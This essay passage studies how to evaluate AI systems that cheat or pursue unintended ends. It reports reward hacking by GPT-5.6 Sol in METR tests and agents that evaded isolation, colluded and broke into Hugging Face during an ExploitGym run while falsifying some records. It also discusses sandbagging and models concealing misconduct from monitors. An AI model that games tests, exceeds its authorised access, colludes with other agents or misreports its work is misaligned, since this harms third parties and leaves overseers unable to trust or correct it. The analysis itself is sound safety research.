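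Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar preferences, and suggested that overlapping training text was the cause. If so, their 23 models provide less evidence than 23 models trained on unrelated text would. A machine that learned only by controlling a factory would not have learned from any of that text, and these experiments give no particular reason to expect that cheating on its production targets, or meeting them honestly, would affect how cruel or kind it became.

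## Scoring AI systems that pursue ends their designers reject

Suppose a company trains a program to run a bottling plant and rewards it for every bottle that a counter on the line registers. The program learns to reverse the conveyor briefly so that the same bottle passes the counter twice. Its score doubles, but the plant ships no more bottles than before. The program has succeeded by the standard of its scoring program, which here is just the counter. If it was instructed to make the count as high as possible, it has followed its instructions too. But it has failed by the intention of its designers, who wanted bottles to sell. It has done nothing very bad by moral standards, unless the company bills customers for the extra count.

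AI researchers call a system misaligned when it pursues ends that its designers reject, but those ends need not be immoral. Suppose a police ministry orders a program to list everyone who attended a peaceful protest, and the program leaves off half the names. It fails whether judged by the scoring program, the instructions or the ministry's intention, but the omission benefits the people left off. A program that listed everyone would meet all three standards and help the ministry do wrong.

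Developers sometimes welcome a result that a test scores as a failure. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes a test in which the model acts as an airline's service agent. A customer wants to change a cheap ticket, which the airline's rules forbid, and the test's designers expected the model to refuse. The model's solution was to have the customer upgrade the ticket first and then change it, which the rules allowed. The test marked this as a failure. Anthropic welcomed the solution, but added that in other settings a clever way around an intended limit could count as reward hacking.

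An observer has to attribute an end before judging success, as the exchange between Fuller and Nagel suggested, and the relevant end here is the airline's. If the airline forbids changes so that people will pay more for flexible tickets, a customer who buys an upgrade has paid more, and the model has served the airline well. If the airline wants each seat to stay with the customer who booked it, the model has found a loophole.

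### Three scores for the same hundred tasks

Evaluators need a rule for scoring runs in which a system cheats. Suppose a system attempts 100 programming tasks. It solves 60 as intended, passes 20 by cheating and fails 20. Its score is 80 per cent if cheating counts as success and 60 per cent if it counts as failure. If the evaluators discard the runs in which it cheated, 80 runs remain and the score is 60/80, or 75 per cent.

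The scores differ because nobody knows how the system would have done on those 20 tasks if it had tried them honestly. Its honest score could be anywhere from 60 per cent, if it would have failed them all, to 80 per cent, if it would have solved them all. Discarding the tasks amounts to assuming that it would have solved 15 of the 20, the same proportion as in the other runs. That is probably too high, since a system has most to gain by cheating on tasks it finds hard.

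Which score to use depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A customer who needs working software should count cheating as failure, because a program that passes its tests without working is useless to them. Someone who wants to know how much damage the system could do should not ignore those 20 runs, because finding a flaw in a test can take more skill than the task itself. A researcher interested only in programming ability should fix the tests and rerun the 20 tasks. All three can choose a score without deciding whether cheating on a test is morally wrong, as long as they know what the designers allowed.

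### Eleven hours or two hundred and seventy

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, met this problem in June 2026 when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its 50% time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, then calculates the task length at which the model's chance of success falls to one half. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* points out that the hours are human working time, not how long the model can run.

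A modest change in the score can produce a large change in the time horizon. Suppose that each of the 100 tasks in the example takes a person eight hours, and that every doubling in length lowers the system's score by five percentage points. A score of 60 per cent falls to 50 after two doublings, so the time horizon is 32 hours. A score of 75 per cent takes five doublings to fall to 50, which gives 256 hours. A score of 80 per cent takes six, which gives 512 hours, sixteen times the horizon for a score of 60 per cent.

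METR (2026) defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallowed. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

| Runs with cheating count as | Score in the example | GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
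|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 80% | over 270 hours | none given |
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 60% | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (discarded) | 75% | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement, because the result depended so heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. The highest figure is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. The lowest figure comes from METR's usual rule, but it treats every task on which the model cheated as one it could not do. METR also thinks that prompts and the exact wording of a task affect how often a model cheats. If so, a developer could change a model's measured skill by rewording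 a sentence in the instructions.

METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its best rivals at software and research tasks. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test results that OpenAI had shared. This seems reasonable, but part of the evidence came from the company whose model METR was judging. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

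### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each a separate running copy of a model that could use a computer. Two members of METR's staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack.

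Each ExploitGym task tells an agent to use a particular weakness in a program to obtain a secret string, called a flag. Its designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible to solve this way, so even a perfect, honest agent would score no more than about 70 per cent. Many agents given impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that the scorer would examine the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained by cheating.

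Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. Their most direct evidence was the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. They had an AI model examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 mentioned getting access to the scorer or information about it, 89 mentioned finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and only 21 mentioned helping other agents. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60 and finding solutions or records for about 30.

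The agents' situation and behaviour support the same conclusion. Many were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so an answer key would have been little use to them. One coordinating agent hoped that Hugging Face's computers might be connected to the programs in its own test, and it seemed to lose interest when its helpers found no connection. Similar evidence about the boy with the sponge would show whether he wanted to clean the clam or open it.

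But learning about the scorer was only a means. Most of the agents apparently wanted the information to pass their own tasks, yet some ruined their own chances of passing in order to gather it for the others. One agent that could have kept working for a long time hesitated to give up that chance, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It thought it had already spoiled its own score and had little to lose, but agents also shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this, but the investigators did not pursue the question. The agents' final goal may have been to raise their own scores, to raise the whole group's scores, or to do what other agents asked of them.

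The agents were also wrong about the scorer. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's scorer did not read the record of their actions at all, so they could have had perfect scores just by handing in the flags they had worked out. Someone who thought that breaking into Hugging Face was their end would call the attack a triumph. Judged by the end that Wijk and colleagues attributed to them, it was an elaborate waste of effort, though a sensible one given what the agents believed. They resemble Williams's man who mixes petrol with tonic because he thinks it is gin. (The investigators don't know whether the agents would eventually have passed their tasks, since many of the runs, including those of the main coordinators, stopped abruptly before they could submit anything.)

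The four standards also lead to different verdicts on the flags and the attack. Handing in a flag without solving the task would have passed the scoring program but broken the instructions and defeated OpenAI's purpose of measuring skill. It would hardly have been immoral, since nobody outside the test would have suffered. Breaking into Hugging Face's computers was morally wrong because the company had not agreed to take part, and it would have been wrong even if OpenAI had ordered it.

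Many of the agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote that it was "outside intended scope", but continued because its task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. Another refused to join, and a third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. The investigators found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. Since the agents could identify the limits and usually ignored them, better instructions alone might not have stopped them.

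The evidence about motives has weaknesses. The investigators had about 1,300 records, most of them very long, and left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. They had no time to check its classification of motives in detail. At least 96 of the records also contained small falsifications by the agents. But the agents aimed these at the scorer and showed little interest in altering their written reasoning, so that reasoning is better evidence of their ends than the record of their actions. The conclusion about the scorer also rests on several kinds of evidence, so it would probably hold even if there were many mistakes in the counts.

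### Separate verdicts on skill and conduct

Developers now publish separate judgments of what a model can do and how it behaves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports the tests the company ran before releasing the model in September. On capability, Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with new ones. It also finds the model at least as good at cybersecurity tasks as Claude Mythos 5.1, and still far from able to replace the company's own researchers. On conduct, it judges the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment to be "low".

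Anthropic had already shown that it could revise its assessment of how its models might behave without revising its assessment of their skills. It had previously rated the risk from misalignment "very low". When it released Mythos 5.1, it attributed the change from that rating to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Although the incidents had not changed the models' skills, they had given Anthropic reason to doubt how the models would use them.

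However, the two kinds of verdict are not fully independent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the low rating with several claims, the first being that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A model that can't hide what it is doing is less dangerous whatever its ends are. So if a later model were much better at concealment, the risk would rise even if it were no more inclined to misbehave.

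The system card also describes a result that is hard to classify as skill or conduct. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it adds for customers. The model helped with legitimate and dual-use security work more often than any other model in the comparison, and it refused malicious requests less often. Both results may come from a single tendency to help with security tasks, which the designers want for legitimate work but reject for malicious requests.

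Its conduct looked better in other tests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that it achieved the best results of any model so far on an automated audit of behaviour in thousands of simulated situations. The company had also added impossible tasks and situations modelled on real incidents to its conduct tests. Including impossible tasks was sensible, because they had led OpenAI's agents to start cheating.

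Outsiders still have limited means of checking such verdicts. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's argument about misalignment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. Reviewers working this way can find gaps in an argument, but they can't discover conduct that the company's own tests missed.

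Poor conduct can be reason enough to withhold a model, however skilled it is. Suppose a very capable model does not reliably stay within the scope its developer has authorised. If the developer refused to release the model, it would be applying its own limits and not a general moral standard. An agent that repairs a fault nobody asked it to touch has exceeded its scope, even though the owner might be grateful. But the developer can't rely on such a model to exceed its limits only in helpful ways, so it would have good reason to refuse.

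### Unable or unwilling

A low score can be misleading too. Plato's archer who misses on purpose gets the same result as an unskilled one, and a model might do badly in a test of dangerous skills because it refuses to use them or hides them. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging.

One way to check whether a model failed because it was unwilling or unable is to test a version with less training in refusing requests. Anthropic did this when it measured Opus 5.5's ability to plan and run a covert political influence campaign in a simulation. This "helpful-only" version did better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. If such a version succeeds where the ordinary model fails, the ordinary model was probably unwilling. If both fail, they may both be unable, but a model that was hiding its skill for some other reason might keep hiding it even after it stopped refusing.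 In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, doubted that Anthropic had checked that earlier model well enough for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance.

Some failures fit neither description. Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, to be weaker than its strongest models at some biological tasks, partly because it kept rechecking its work needlessly and made its solutions too elaborate. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi disputed whether such habits show a lack of capability. His doubt is reasonable if a user can stop the habit by telling the model to keep its answer simple, since a malicious user could do the same. If the model keeps rechecking regardless of instructions, the habit limits what people can do with it just as ignorance would.

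Evaluators can check whether a low-scoring model has a skill by changing the instructions or incentives and seeing whether the score rises. If it does, the model already had the skill. If it doesn't, they can train the model on a few examples of the task, but then they may be teaching it the skill they were looking for. A large improvement after very little training suggests that the skill was already there, but no definite amount of training separates revealing a skill from teaching it.

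Evaluators can also read the model's reasoning, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had avoided training the model on the content of that reasoning, because a model that lost reward for writing down bad intentions might learn to leave them out. METR found the model's obvious cheating somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI's monitoring could catch and report this misconduct, it would probably also catch something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power.

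METR added that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The excellent audit results of Opus 5.5 could therefore reflect either better conduct or better concealment, and Anthropic lists among the limitations of its Risk Report that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Better conduct is the more natural explanation where there is no sign of concealment, but METR thinks no ordinary test before release can settle the matter, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.
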